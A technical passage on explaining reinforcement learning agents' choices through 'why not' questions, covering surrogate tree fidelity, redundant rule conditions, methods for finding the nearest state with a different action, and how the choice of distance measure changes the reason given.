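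A larger model doesn't always match the agent better. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) report that a tree with 100 leaves chose the same action as their agent in 78.3% of test states, while a forest of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes did so in 63.3%. The single tree's score rises to 99.9% if a match among the top three actions counts, but that figure is of little use for a why-not question, since the fact and the foil may both be in the top three.

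Some agents choose a number, such as a motor force, which a tree will rarely match exactly. *ORCAID* (2026), a rule-extraction method for such agents, therefore measures fidelity as the average squared error on test data.

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, start from written explanations and turn them into rules, so that they can test them. They record at least 10,000 steps of an agent's behaviour and convert each feature into levels such as "low" and "high". For each action, their program groups similar states and writes down the levels that the common states in a group share. This gives sentences such as "I do this action when throughput is low and tilt is high." A reader will probably assume that the agent takes this action whenever the condition holds, so the program applies the sentence as a rule and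 checks:

- how many states no rule covers,
- how many conditions appear under more than one action,
- how often the rules choose the agent's action,
- how much reward the rules earn when they control the task themselves.

With two levels per feature, the rules matched the agent's action in 74.7% of states, averaged over four tasks. With five levels, this rose to 80.2%, while the average explanation grew from about 15 conditions to 20. The number of conditions that appeared under more than one action fell from 2.9 to 0.8. Terra and colleagues also tested Hayes and Shah's 2017 text-based method. On two of the tasks it produced no explanation, because every combination of high and low values occurred among the states for an action, which left no condition to report.

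Gaps and conflicts can't arise in a decision tree, since every state follows exactly one path. The tests of fidelity and reward still apply to trees, and the rules that do best on one test can do worse on the other. In one of the four tasks, the agent tilts antennas in a simulated phone network. The rules that earned the most reward there (10.88, against the agent's 11.08) matched the agent's action in only 70% of states. The most faithful rules matched it in 80% but earned 10.10.

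A tree's performance is a poor guide to whether it explains the agent it imitates. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports a LunarLander tree that earned an average of 233 points while imitating an agent that earned 149. A tree that scores so much higher is almost certainly acting differently from the agent, so its rules would give a misleading account of the agent's choices. Researchers who want a tree to replace an agent often judge it by its performance. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), the main measure was whether a tree with a depth of seven could keep its balance for 1,000 steps.

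### One policy, two sets of rules

Different sets of rules can match a policy with 100% fidelity. A tree that tests the battery first, as before, fits the delivery robot's policy, and a tree that tests the charger first fits it equally well.

| State | Robot's action | Rule if the tree tests the battery first | Rule if the tree tests the charger first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual state (40%, 1 km) | Deliver | Battery 35% or more, charger less than 3 km away | The same |
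| A (30%, 1 km) | Recharge | Battery under 35% | Battery under 35%, charger less than 3 km away |
| B (40%, 4 km) | Recharge | Battery 35% or more, charger 3 km away or more | Charger 3 km away or more |

The rule for state B has lost its battery condition, and the rule for state A has gained a condition on the charger. Yet both trees choose the same action in every possible state, so they would score equally on any measure of fidelity. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) calls such trees *predictively equivalent*.

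Either version can confuse an operator who asks why the robot didn't recharge and gets state B for comparison. The first tree's rule for B seems to require at least 35% charge before the robot will go to a distant charger, which would be absurd. The second tree's rule for delivering includes the battery but its rule for recharging doesn't, so the battery may look like part of the difference between the two states, although both have 40% charge.

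The learning algorithm usually puts first the test that best sorts the listed examples. Adding more low-battery states to the list could therefore reorder the tests and change the rule the operator sees, even though the robot has not changed.

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described a more general version of this problem, which he called the Rashomon effect. Many models can fit the same data equally well but differ on which variables matter. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) shows that the effect also occurs inside neural networks. Several networks trained to imitate the same expert differed internally, even though they were verified to behave identically. A tree that matches an agent perfectly therefore describes what the agent does in each state, but not necessarily how the agent computes it.

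Similar rules don't guarantee similar behaviour, either. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) extracted rules from separately trained agents and found that their rule sets had an overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical. But on fresh states the agents chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, which was no better than chance. Checking whether a tree matches an agent requires running both on the same states.

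### Removing redundant conditions

The battery condition in the first tree's rule for state B is *redundant* because the distance to the charger is enough for the tree to predict recharging. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) calls a feature on a path redundant if the other conditions on the path guarantee the prediction.

For the delivery robot, changing the order of the tests only moves the redundancy to another rule. Izza and colleagues proved that some redundancy is unavoidable for policies of this form. Suppose the agent takes an action exactly when at least one of m yes-or-no features is true. Any tree that gets every case right must then have a path with m conditions where one would be enough. The tree has to test some feature first, and every path that continues past that test includes its result as a condition.

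Fortunately, redundant conditions are easy to remove. For each feature in a rule, the procedure of Izza and colleagues does the following:

1. Let the feature take any value, and keep the rule's other conditions.
2. Go through the tree from the top. At a test on a free feature, or on one that the rule doesn't mention, follow both branches. At any other test, follow only the branches that the rule allows.
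3. If the search reaches a leaf with a different action, put the condition back. If it doesn't, leave the condition out for good.

The procedure might begin by freeing the battery level in the first tree's rule for state B. Below 35%, the search reaches "recharge" at once. At 35% or more, it reaches the test on the charger's distance, where the rule allows only 3 km or more, and this also leads to "recharge". The procedure can therefore drop the battery condition. If it then frees the charger's distance as well, the search reaches "deliver", so it has to keep that condition. The remaining rule is "charger 3 km away or more", the same as in the second tree. The procedure searches the tree once per feature, and it took negligible time in the experiments of Izza and colleagues.

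Redundancy is very common. Izza and colleagues found it even in published trees that researchers had optimised to be small and readable, where between 55% and 75% of the paths had at least one redundant feature. One such tree, for tic-tac-toe, has a rule with conditions on five squares, although an x in each of two particular squares is enough to determine the prediction. The full rule fits only one combination of values for the five squares, while the shortened rule fits eight. Removing redundant conditions can therefore broaden some of the very narrow rules that memorising produces, without changing any prediction.

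However, it doesn't always make two equivalent trees agree. For a robot with 30% charge and a charger 4 km away, the first tree gives the rule "battery under 35%", and the second gives "charger 3 km away or more". Each rule is a sufficient reason to recharge and contains nothing redundant. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish et al., 2025) solves this by combining all the leaves for a prediction into one minimal logical formula, which is the same for every equivalent tree. For the delivery robot, the formula would be "battery under 35%, or charger 3 km away or more". A system that used it could tell the operator that both reasons apply.

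When features depend on one another, the removal procedure may also keep a condition that is needed only for impossible states, because it checks every combination of feature values. For example, it checks states in which a StackBot is holding a box and has its full capacity left.

### Checking the rules before showing them

A system can catch many mismatches by checking that the agent and the tree choose the same action in both states it is about to compare. Suppose the foil state is (34%, 1 km), where the delivery robot recharges, and the tree has learned the wrong threshold of 30%. The tree would choose "deliver" there, as it does in the actual state, so without this check the system would show the same rule twice. If the foil state comes from the list that trained the tree, a tree that has memorised the list will pass. The check matters more if the system finds the foil state by querying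 the agent, as Elashkin and Grumberg's program does, because that state may not be in the tree's training data.

The system should also measure fidelity around the state in the question. A why-not answer depends on this region because the search for a foil state starts there. Suppose the robot's battery level takes whole percentages from 0 to 100 and the charger's distance whole kilometres from 0 to 10, which gives 1,111 states. A tree whose only error is the 30% threshold is wrong in 15 of them, those with 30% to 34% charge and the charger less than 3 km away. Its overall fidelity is 98.6%, but all 15 errors are among the 63 states within 10 percentage points and 1 km of the state in the question, where fidelity is only 76%.

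Each rule also needs its own test, since a reader will apply it to any state that meets its conditions. The system can draw states that meet those conditions and count how often the agent takes the stated action. Farooq and Iqbal similarly tested the leaves of their drone trees on held-out data and found an average of 94%, below the overall fidelity of 97.9%. If every leaf counted equally in that average, the rules for rarer situations were less reliable. This test is best run after removing redundant conditions, because a shortened rule covers more states and may include some where the tree is wrong.

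If a rule fails, developers can add to the list the states where the tree and the agent disagree, then retrain the tree. Until then, the system can show the user the two states and the agent's action in each, without a rule.

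## Searching for the nearest state with the other action

A program needs a foil state before it can compare rules to answer a why-not question. PolicyExplainer takes one from its stored list, but a program can also compute one from the surrogate tree or find one by querying the agent. The table shows what four kinds of search find for the delivery robot at (40%, 1 km). The robot would recharge if its battery were under 35% or the charger were at least 3 km away.

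| Search | What it needs | Foil state it finds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan a stored list | States with the agent's action in each | (40%, 4 km) | Misses states that aren't in the list |
| Compute the nearest point in the tree | A surrogate tree | (40%, 3 km) | Repeats the tree's errors |
| Shift one threshold at a time | A surrogate tree | (40%, 3.01 km) | Can't change two features together |
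| Query the agent outward | The agent itself | (40%, 3 km) | May need a huge number of queries |

### Scanning a stored list

The scan is simple and quick, taking at most 10,368 distance calculations for StackBot. The agent takes the foil action in every state the scan returns. If the list contains every state, as StackBot's does, the result is also the nearest of all foil states.

Suppose the delivery robot's list includes a state where the charger is 2 km away and the robot delivers, and state B, where the charger is 4 km away and the robot recharges, but nothing in between. The scan returns state B, although the robot would already recharge at 3 km. If the system reports only the foil state, the operator correctly learns that the robot would have recharged with the charger 4 km away, but could wrongly expect a delivery at 3.5 km.

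A gap in the list can also change the reason given to the operator. If the closest recharging states in the list were (34%, 1 km) and (40%, 8 km), the scan would pick the first, because its distance is 6 and the second's is 7. The operator would then be told about the battery, even though moving the charger by 2 km would have been enough to make the agent recharge.

In *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, Keane and Smyth (2020) measured how often cases from different classes are close to each other in 20 standard datasets. In nearly every dataset, less than 1% of these pairs differed in two features or fewer. They counted any difference in a number, however small, but the share usually stayed very low when they ignored differences of up to 1%.

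Counting pairs makes the shortage look worse than it is, because each case needs only one close partner. A case with 10 close partners among 5,000 would still score only 0.2%. The datasets also hold records such as credit applications and medical tests, whereas in a grid task like Taxi, most states have several neighbours that differ in one feature by one step. The finding is more worrying for the HIV agent, which has 568 stored states and six continuous measurements.

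A system that can query the agent can improve on what the scan finds. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) starts from the nearest stored case of another class and copies its feature values into the actual case one at a time, checking the model's output as it goes. If the nearest stored recharging state were (38%, 4 km), copying only the charger's distance would give (40%, 4 km). The robot recharges there too, so the answer can leave out the difference in battery. The procedure always finds an answer if the list contains a foil state, since copying every value reproduces that state.

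However, the copied values still come from the list, so the charger stays at 4 km. To find the real threshold, the system can query the agent halfway between the two states, at 2.5 km, then keep halving the interval in which the action changes. Five queries would locate the 3 km threshold to within 0.1 km.

### Computing the nearest point in the tree

Each rule of a surrogate tree covers a box in the space of states, with a lower and an upper limit for every feature. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, use this to compute the nearest point exactly. For every leaf with the foil action, they move each feature of the actual state just far enough to fit the box:

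- If the value is already within the limits, it stays the same.
- If it is below the lower limit, it rises to that limit.
- If it is above the upper limit, it falls to that limit.

The new value is therefore the median of the old value and the two limits. The method then keeps the resulting point closest to the actual state.

The delivery robot's tree has two rules for recharging. The box for rule 1 covers batteries under 35% at any distance from the charger, so its nearest point is (35%, 1 km), which is 5 away. The box for rule 3 covers batteries of 35% or more with the charger at least 3 km away, so its nearest point is (40%, 3 km), which is 2 away. The method returns (40%, 3 km), which lies exactly on the robot's real threshold and fills the gap in the list.

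A point computed this way always lies on the edge of its box, where the action may not have changed yet. For example, the robot still delivers with exactly 35% charge. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada suggest shrinking each box by a small margin. If the battery level is measured in whole percentages, a margin of one percentage point gives 34%, where the robot recharges.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada also compared their method with a scan of stored cases, using trees whose tests combine several features. On breast cancer data, the average distance was 0.35 for the computed points and 0.86 for the stored cases. On data about printed letters, the distances were 0.02 and 0.19. When a quarter of the letter features had to keep their values, the scan found a suitable case only 19% of the time, and with 62% fixed it never did, while their method always found a suitable point. For ordinary trees, their method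 took no more than 140 milliseconds on average.

Holding some features fixed matters because the nearest point can be absurd. One of their trees predicted that a 25-year-old machine operator earned less than $50,000 a year. The nearest point with a higher prediction had a different race, a different country of birth and a small capital loss. When they fixed race, country and sex, the nearest point differed in education, marital status and weekly hours instead. A system for StackBot would need its own limits to rule out positions between two cells and states in which the robot holds a box while its full capacity is free.

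Errors in the tree affect this method more than a scan, because it picks points right beside the tree's thresholds. If the tree had put the charger's threshold at 2.5 km, the computed foil state would be (40%, 2.5 km), where the robot still delivers. If running the agent on the computed point reveals such an error, the system can try a point further inside the box, and then the next-closest leaf.

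van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, use the tree differently. They first sample cases and label them with the output of the model they want to explain. They then train a new tree for each question, only to separate the foil from everything else, and give more weight to samples near the case in question. In this *foil tree*, they find the leaf that contains the case, which they call the fact-leaf. From there they go to the foil-leaf that is the fewest tests away. The answer consists of the tests that lead to the foil-leaf but not to the fact-leaf, after merging any that concern the same feature.

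Counting tests makes the answer depend on the order of the tests. The delivery robot's first tree tests the battery first, and its leaf for delivering hangs from the same test as the leaf for distant chargers, so the answer is about the charger. In the equivalent tree that tests the charger first, the leaf for delivering hangs from the same test as the leaf for low batteries, so the answer is about the battery. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's method returns (40%, 3 km) for both trees because the trees' foil boxes together cover the same states.

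Foil trees give short answers, averaging 1.33 conditions in tests on three datasets with four kinds of model. The trees' agreement with the models averaged 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But for three of the four models trained on diabetes data, the method sometimes found no difference between fact and foil. van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that the closest leaf may cover few cases or have a high error rate. They propose searching further through the tree for a more accurate leaf, though this makes the answer longer.

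### Shifting one threshold at a time

The explanation system in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* searches only along the path of the actual state. It starts with the test closest to the leaf, moves that feature's value 0.01 past the threshold, and checks whether the tree now gives the foil action. If it doesn't, the system moves to the next test. A path rarely has more than a few tests, so this search takes the least computation of the four.

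In the paper's example from the strategy game StarCraft II, a user asks why the agent doesn't build barracks. The agent has 3 barracks, and its path through the tree includes the tests "no more than 5 units" and "more than 2 barracks". The system changes the number of barracks from 3 to 1.99, which changes the tree's action to "build barracks". The explanation then contrasts the actual value, 3, with 1.99.

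No player can have 1.99 barracks. The test is whether the player has more than 2, so having exactly 2 would have been enough to change the tree's action. Rounding 1.99 to 2 gives the right answer here, but rounding doesn't always work. For the delivery robot, the same procedure would lower the battery to 34.99%, which rounds to 35%, and at 35% the robot delivers. It is better to step to the next value the feature can have.

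Changing a single feature is often not enough. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner is cleaning with 70% charge, 6 metres from its dock, and its owner asks why it didn't stop and beep. It beeps only if the battery is below 30% and the dock is more than 10 metres away. The path for cleaning tests only the battery. Moving the battery past the threshold makes the robot drive back to the dock instead, and the path has no other test to change. Computing the nearest point in the box for beeping would give the right answer, which changes both features.

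If the search stops at its first success, the result can also depend on the order of the tests, as it does for foil trees. Madumal and colleagues limit the tree to as many leaves as the agent has actions. If two leaves of such a tree have the same action, some other action has no leaf, and no search of the tree will find it, however often the agent takes it.

### Querying the agent outward

The program of Elashkin and Grumberg, which queries the agent directly, uses a *breadth-first search*. It examines all the states one step from the actual state, then all those two steps away, and so on. A step raises or lowers a number by one unit or replaces one category with another. Their program works like this:

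1. It puts the actual state in a queue.
2. It takes the next state from the queue and runs the agent on it.
3. If the agent acts as it did in the actual state, the program adds the state to a *region of unchanged action* and queues all its neighbours that it hasn't seen before.
4. If the agent acts differently, the program records the state as part of the region's boundary and doesn't queue its neighbours.
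5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty.

The boundary states closest to the actual state are the *minimal counterfactuals*. They are certain to be the nearest states with a different action, because the program has already checked every closer state. A faster version stops once it has checked all the states at the distance at which the action first changed.

If the delivery robot's features take whole percentages and whole kilometres, the fast version finds (40%, 3 km) after running the agent on 12 states. The full version continues until it has mapped the whole region where the robot delivers, which consists of the 198 states with 35% to 100% charge and the charger 0 to 2 km away. Rule 2 covers exactly these states. The program finds them without a tree, but it returns a set of states that someone would still have to turn into a rule.

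Elashkin and Grumberg applied the program to Taxi agents at different stages of training. In a state where the trained agent picked up its passenger, the region had only three states, which differed only in destination. In a state where the taxi drove south towards a passenger, the region had 125 of the task's 500 states. A half-trained agent wrongly drove north in the second state, and its region was a single state, so any one-step change altered its action. How large a region should be therefore varies with the action, because picking up a passenger should depend on the exact positions of taxi and passenger, while driving south is right in many situations.

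They also tested an agent in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid tasks, where it had to cross an empty room to reach a goal. In one state where the agent moved forward, the region had 16 states and looked like a corridor. Shifting the agent one cell to the side made it turn to line up with the goal again. In another state, the region had two states, and moving the agent up one cell made it turn right. Elashkin and Grumberg call this second decision brittle. It may be harmless, since an empty room often has several equally short routes to the goal and the agent can switch between them without lengthening its path.

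The program looks for a change to any other action. This is useful if the user names no foil, but a user who does name one may get an answer about a different action. For example, suppose a thermostat heats below 18 °C, does nothing from 18 to 24 °C, and cools above 24 °C. If someone asks at 16 °C why it isn't cooling, the program finds that heating stops at 18 °C and searches no further in that direction, so it never reaches a temperature at which the thermostat cools.

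To search for a named foil, the program would need to stop only at a state where the agent takes the foil action, and continue past states where the agent takes some third action. It would also need a limit on distance or on the number of queries, because a search for an action the agent never takes would otherwise go through every state it can reach by single steps. The first foil state it finds would still be the nearest, measured in steps.

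The number of queries grows quickly with the number of features. Within 10 steps of a state there are up to 221 states if it has two features, as the delivery robot's does, and up to 134,245 if it has six. Some tasks also have too many actions for a search to target a particular one. In Gajcin and colleagues' test on a simulated bike-sharing network, the agent chose which of five stations to take bikes from, where to send them and how many to move, up to ten. That makes 250 possible actions, so they accepted any change of action as a counterfactual.

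In their test, three methods that explore the states an agent could reach, or could have reached, took an average of 35, 71 and 191 seconds per decision. A fourth method used a neural network trained for more than half a day to generate foil states. It took less than a millisecond, but 18% of its states broke basic rules, for example by putting more bikes at a station than it has room for.

A search can't move in single steps through features that vary continuously, so in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017) sample random points around the actual case. They begin with a small ball and halve its radius until all the points sampled inside it give the same output as the actual case. Then they sample successive thin shells outward until a point gives a different output. Finally, they reset the features that changed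 least to their original values, one by one, for as long as the output stays different.

In one example, a model predicted from 58 features that a news article would not be popular, and the search found that changing two of them reversed the prediction. To apply the method to an agent, a system would sample states until it found one where the agent takes the foil action. Because the sampling is random, that state may not be the nearest one, and a second run may return a different state. If the agent takes the foil action only in a thin slice of the state space, the search may skip over it.

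### Ties

Two foil states can be equally close. If the delivery robot had 36% charge with the charger 1 km away, lowering the battery to 34% or moving the charger to 3 km would each be a change of two units. Mishra and colleagues give no rule for such ties. If a scan kept the first state it found, whether the operator hears about the battery or the charger would depend on the order of the list.

Elashkin and Grumberg's program returns all the tied states, which is safer, but the list can be long and repetitive. A system can group the states by rule and show one for each. Here it should tell the operator that the robot would have recharged if it had less than 35% charge, or if the charger were at least 3 km away.

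The system should treat near ties the same way, because a small change in how it measures distance could reverse their order. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's method can return the closest point in every foil leaf, sorted by distance, so the system can add the reason from the second point when that point is almost as close as the first.

### Foils that the agent never takes

When a search finds no foil state, what the system can report depends on how much the search covered. If the list of states is complete, the system can report that the agent never takes the action. If the list is partial, as it is for the HIV agent, the system can report only that the agent didn't choose the treatment in any of the 568 states checked. If the surrogate tree has no leaf for the action, that isn't evidence about the agent, and the system should search the list or query the agent.

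For an agent that uses a neural network, a *verifier* can sometimes determine whether a foil state exists. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) describes a verifier as a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the output. It either finds an input in the range that meets the condition or proves that none exists. The paper uses a verifier to find out which features are enough to guarantee an agent's action, but a verifier could also check whether any state within the allowed ranges leads to the foil action. A proof that none does would justify saying that the agent "never" chooses that action within those ranges. If the verifier finds such a state, repeating the query with narrower ranges around the actual state would bring the system closer to the nearest foil state. Verification can be slow, because the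 time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Sometimes the rules of the task didn't allow the agent to take the foil action. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which deals with agents that have explicit beliefs, goals and plans, accepts a foil only if it could have been the first step of another way to reach the same goal. When the user names no foil, it combines the explanations for all the foils that pass this test. A reinforcement learning system could similarly check whether the task allows the foil in the actual state. If it doesn't, the system should tell the user that the action was impossible.

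A search that finds no state can also answer the user's question. When Gary asked why StackBot didn't pick up a second box, he could have required the remaining capacity to stay at 1. A search of the complete list would then have found no foil state, and he would have learned, without asking a second question, that the robot never holds two boxes.

### Foil states that are far away

A search may find a foil state that has little in common with the actual one. Miller cites Lipton's view that a contrastive question makes sense only if fact and foil have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. If the nearest patient for whom the HIV agent recommends another treatment differs in all six measurements, almost nothing stands out, so a doctor will learn little from comparing the two patients.

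The system should first query the agent at states between the actual state and the stored one to find out whether the distance comes from a gap in the list or from the agent itself. If the agent takes the foil action at a state much closer to the actual one, the list had a gap, and the closer state should replace the stored one. If it doesn't, the agent may take that action only in very different circumstances, although queries along one line can't rule out a closer foil state in another direction.

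There is no established limit on how far away the other state can be. Keane and Smyth count a counterfactual as good if it differs in no more than two features. They base this on research into how people learn unfamiliar categories, and note that nobody had tested it specifically for explanations. The limit also doesn't account for the size of each difference. The thermostat has only one feature, so comparing 16 °C with 25 °C meets the limit, even though it skips the whole range in which the thermostat does nothing.

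In such cases the system should tell the user how many features differ, by how much, and what the agent does in between. For the thermostat, it could say that the heating stops at 18 °C and the cooling starts only above 24 °C. If too many features differ to describe this way, the "when" answer is more useful, because it doesn't suggest that the agent was close to taking the foil action.

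## Choosing a measure of distance

To find the nearest foil state, a program needs a way to decide which of two states is nearer. Amgoud and Cooper (2026) observe in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that explanation programs generally look for the closest input with a different output, but define "closest" in different ways. For why-not questions, a different definition may lead the program to a foil state that falls under a different rule, and then the user gets a different reason.

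PolicyExplainer uses Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each feature. Mishra and colleagues state this choice in one sentence. They don't mention putting the features on a common scale first, and they don't compare Euclidean distance with any other measure.

On a map, this gives the straight-line distance between two points. For a list of features, it is a good guide to similarity only if four assumptions hold:

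- A difference of 1 means about the same in every feature.
- The numbers are in a meaningful order, so that a value of 1 really is more like 2 than like 4.
- The features vary independently of one another.
- The user cares about all the features equally.

A robot's row and column on a grid roughly meet these assumptions. Many other features don't.

### Units and scaling

For the delivery robot at (40%, 1 km), the nearest recharging state is B (40%, 4 km) if the designers record the charger's distance in kilometres, but A (30%, 1 km) if they record it in metres. The reason given to the operator changes from the charger's distance to the battery level, although the robot behaves identically.

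In the HIV task, the same fault could give too little weight to a feature that doctors care about. The two stable conditions of an untreated patient differ by 63,504 virus copies and 353,084 killer cells per millilitre. If these were the only two features, the virus would account for about 3% of the squared distance between the conditions, although one condition has less than a hundredth as much virus as the other.

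The usual remedy is to divide each difference by a number cᵢ that reflects how much the feature varies:

d(s, s′) = √[Σᵢ ((fᵢ − fᵢ′) / cᵢ)²]

Here fᵢ and fᵢ′ are the values of feature i in the two states. Switching from kilometres to metres now multiplies both the difference and the divisor by 1,000, so the result stays the same.

The simplest divisor is the feature's range, its highest value minus its lowest. If the battery ranges over 100 percentage points and the charger's distance over 10 km, A is at a distance of 0.10 and B at 0.30, so the answer is about the battery. Range scaling is easy to explain, and no feature can contribute a difference of more than 1. But a single extreme state can change the result. If the list contained one state with the charger 50 km away, B would be at 0.06 and the answer would switch back to the charger.

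Dividing by the standard deviation, the typical distance of a feature's values from their average, makes the result less sensitive to one extreme state. But the result still depends on which states the developers count. Over all 1,111 combinations of whole percentages and whole kilometres, the standard deviations are 29.2 points and 3.2 km, which puts A at 0.34 and B at 0.95. If the robot recharges often, the standard deviations over the states it visits might instead be 5 points and 3 km, which would put A at 2 and B at 1. For this robot, a 10-point drop in charge is more unusual than an extra 3 km. Visited states seem the better basis because they reflect what is normal for the agent, but they can be hard to collect before the agent is in use.

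A third divisor is even less sensitive to extreme values. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, recommends a measure from earlier work with Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt:

d(s, s′) = Σᵢ |fᵢ − fᵢ′| / MADᵢ

A feature's *median absolute deviation* (MAD) is the median of how far its values are from their own median. Over the robot's 1,111 states, the MADs are 25 points and 3 km, so A is at a distance of 0.4 and B at 1.

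The formula divides by zero when the MAD is zero. Russell notes that this always happens with yes-or-no features, because at least half the values equal the median. It also happens with any numeric feature that has the same value in more than half of the states, such as the distance to the charger for a robot that is docked most of the day. For yes-or-no features, Russell uses a rescaled standard deviation instead.

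Dividing by any of these constants still treats a rise from 415 to 4,150 virus copies as equal to one from 60,000 to 63,735, which is a problem for a count that varies over several powers of ten. Taking logarithms first gives every tenfold rise the same distance, which is probably closer to how a doctor would compare two patients.

### Adding up the differences

The measure Russell recommends, *Manhattan distance*, also adds the differences without squaring them. It is named after the distance a person walks along a grid of streets. Squaring makes several small differences count for less than one large difference with the same total, so using Euclidean distance is more likely to change many features at once.

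Suppose the delivery robot's list lacks state A but contains state C (20%, 3 km), where the robot also recharges. After range scaling, C differs from the actual state by 0.2 in each feature, and B differs by 0.3 in one. C is nearer by Euclidean distance, which squares the differences (0.28 against 0.30 for B), but B is nearer by Manhattan distance, which does not (0.3 against 0.4 for C). The first tree's path for C ends at the rule "battery under 35%", and its path for B ends at the rule about distant chargers, so the choice of distance determines which reason the operator gets.

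The main argument for Manhattan distance is that it favors changing few features, and a short list of differences is easier to understand. This advantage is smaller when a program computes the nearest point in a surrogate tree, because that method leaves a feature unchanged if its value already fits the foil rule.

A program can also count the changed features directly. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the formula as a share of all n features:

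d_H(s, s′) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[fᵢ ≠ fᵢ′]

The bracket is 1 if the feature differs and 0 if it doesn't. This measure needs no units, works for any type of feature and favours short answers. But it doesn't account for the size of a change. Brughmans and colleagues point out that for a loan applicant, a $200 raise and a $10,000 raise would count as the same distance.

Counting also produces many ties. Amgoud and Cooper use the example of a program that suggests where to take a friend, based on the temperature and the friend's favourite activity. In freezing weather, with a friend who likes climbing, the program suggests the cinema. It would have suggested the mountains if the weather had been mild or the friend had preferred skiing. Each alternative changes one feature, so counting gives both the same distance.

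Sokol and colleagues describe a compromise, λd + (1 − λ)d_H, where d is a distance that accounts for size and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With range-scaled Euclidean distance and λ at 0.5, B is at 0.40 and C at 0.64, so the program picks B, the state with only one difference. But λ is another setting that someone has to choose, and no value is right for every task.

### Features that aren't ordinary numbers

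In Taxi, the passenger's location is a code: 0 for the red stand, 1 for green, 2 for yellow, 3 for blue and 4 for inside the taxi. Euclidean distance treats these codes as quantities, so a passenger at the red stand counts as four times as far from being in the taxi as one at the blue stand, wherever the taxi is.

In one state that Elashkin and Grumberg analysed, the taxi is at the red stand and picks up a passenger who is waiting there. Suppose it would have driven south if the passenger had been anywhere else, and the user asks why it didn't. By Euclidean distance, the nearest state in which it drives south has the passenger at the green stand, at a distance of 1, only because green has the next number. If the designers had swapped the numbers for green and yellow, the passenger would be at the yellow stand instead. In both cases the user might think that the particular stand matters, when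 the taxi would drive south as long as the passenger wasn't at the red one.

Elashkin and Grumberg avoid this fault with a *hybrid distance*. It adds up the differences in the numerical features and adds 1 for each category that differs:

d(s, s′) = Σ |fᵢ − fᵢ′| over the numerical features + Σ 1[fᵢ ≠ fᵢ′] over the categories

The passenger's four alternative locations are now all at a distance of 1. A system that returns all the ties can conclude that the taxi picked up the passenger because the passenger was there.

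The hybrid distance does not scale numerical features. This does no harm in Taxi, where rows and columns are both measured in cells. For the delivery robot, the hybrid distance puts A at 10 and B at 3, but B moves to 3,000 if distance is measured in metres, so the choice of units again determines which is nearer. Brughmans and colleagues treat categories the same way but scale numerical features by their range, which is safer for mixed units.

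Scaling also changes how much a category counts compared with a number. Taxi's rows run from 0 to 4, so after range scaling, moving the taxi one row counts as 0.25, while moving the passenger to another stand still counts as 1. In the pickup state, either change alters the taxi's action. The hybrid distance rates the two changes as equally distant, but range scaling makes the taxi's move nearer. Neither result is wrong, because the task doesn't determine how many cells a change of stand should equal.

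The table compares the measures for the delivery robot, with the standard deviations and MADs taken over all 1,111 combinations.

| Measure | A (30%, 1 km) | B (40%, 4 km) | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, in kilometres | 10 | 3 | Charger |
| Euclidean, in metres | 10 | 3,000 | Battery |
| Euclidean, divided by range | 0.10 | 0.30 | Battery |
| Euclidean, divided by standard deviation | 0.34 | 0.95 | Battery |
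| Manhattan, divided by MAD | 0.40 | 1.00 | Battery |
| Share of features changed | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| Hybrid, in kilometres | 10 | 3 | Charger |

Some features, such as compass direction and hour of the day, are circular, so the difference between two values should be measured the shorter way round the circle. Directions of 350 and 10 degrees are 20 degrees apart, but subtraction gives 340. Elashkin and Grumberg treat an agent's direction in MiniGrid as a category, which is simple but counts a quarter turn and a half turn as equal.

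Other features mix numbers with special codes. In Russell's example from a credit dataset, one feature records the number of months since a borrower's last delinquency. It also uses −7 to mean that a condition, such as having had a delinquency, isn't met, and −8 to mean that the record has no usable information. The difference between −7 and −8 doesn't represent a month. Russell splits such a feature into a number and a set of yes-or-no features, one per code, and requires each record to use either the number or exactly one code. A robot's sensors can cause the same problem. If the delivery robot records −1 when it can't locate its charger, Euclidean distance treats that reading as almost the same as a charger at 0 km.

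### Features that move together

The delivery robot usually leaves its charger with a full battery and uses up charge as it drives away. It is therefore often far from the charger with a low battery, but rarely with a full one. None of the measures so far accounts for this.

*Mahalanobis distance* does so by using the covariance matrix Σ, a table of how strongly each pair of features varies together:

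d(s, s′) = √[(s − s′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − s′)]

If the features are uncorrelated, Mahalanobis distance equals Euclidean distance with each feature divided by its standard deviation. Suppose instead that the robot's battery charge and its distance from the charger have a correlation of −0.8. A state with one standard deviation less charge and one standard deviation more distance than the current state follows the usual pattern, so it is only 1.05 away. A state with one standard deviation more of both goes against the pattern and is 3.16 away. The scaled Euclidean distance is 1.41 for both.

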